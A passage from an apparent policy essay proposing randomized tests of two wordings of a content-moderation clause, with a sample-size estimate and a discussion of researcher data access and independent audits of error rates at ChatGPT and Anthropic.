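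A better test would compare two wordings of the same clause, because some clauses are harder to apply than others however they are worded. Software can match a known image of child abuse almost mechanically, while cruelty would be hard to judge under any wording. The provider could take borderline cases that the drafters have already decided and randomly assign each one to reviewers using either the old text or the new one. Classifiers could decide every case under both.

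This test would be a small amount of work for a large provider. If reviewers erred in 6% of cases under one wording and 4% under the other, a test with about 1,900 cases per wording would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewing all 3,800 cases at 15 minutes each would take about 950 hours. The result would apply only to cases like those in the test.

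Outsiders may be able to do some of this for ChatGPT. From January 2027, approved researchers can ask OpenAI for data to study the risks that the Act covers, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. Whether they can get records of bans over private chats may depend on how much of ChatGPT the designation includes, which is unsettled. OpenAI or Anthropic could already let an independent auditor examine the sampled cases in confidence and publish the error rates by clause, which would reveal very little to anyone trying to evade the rules.
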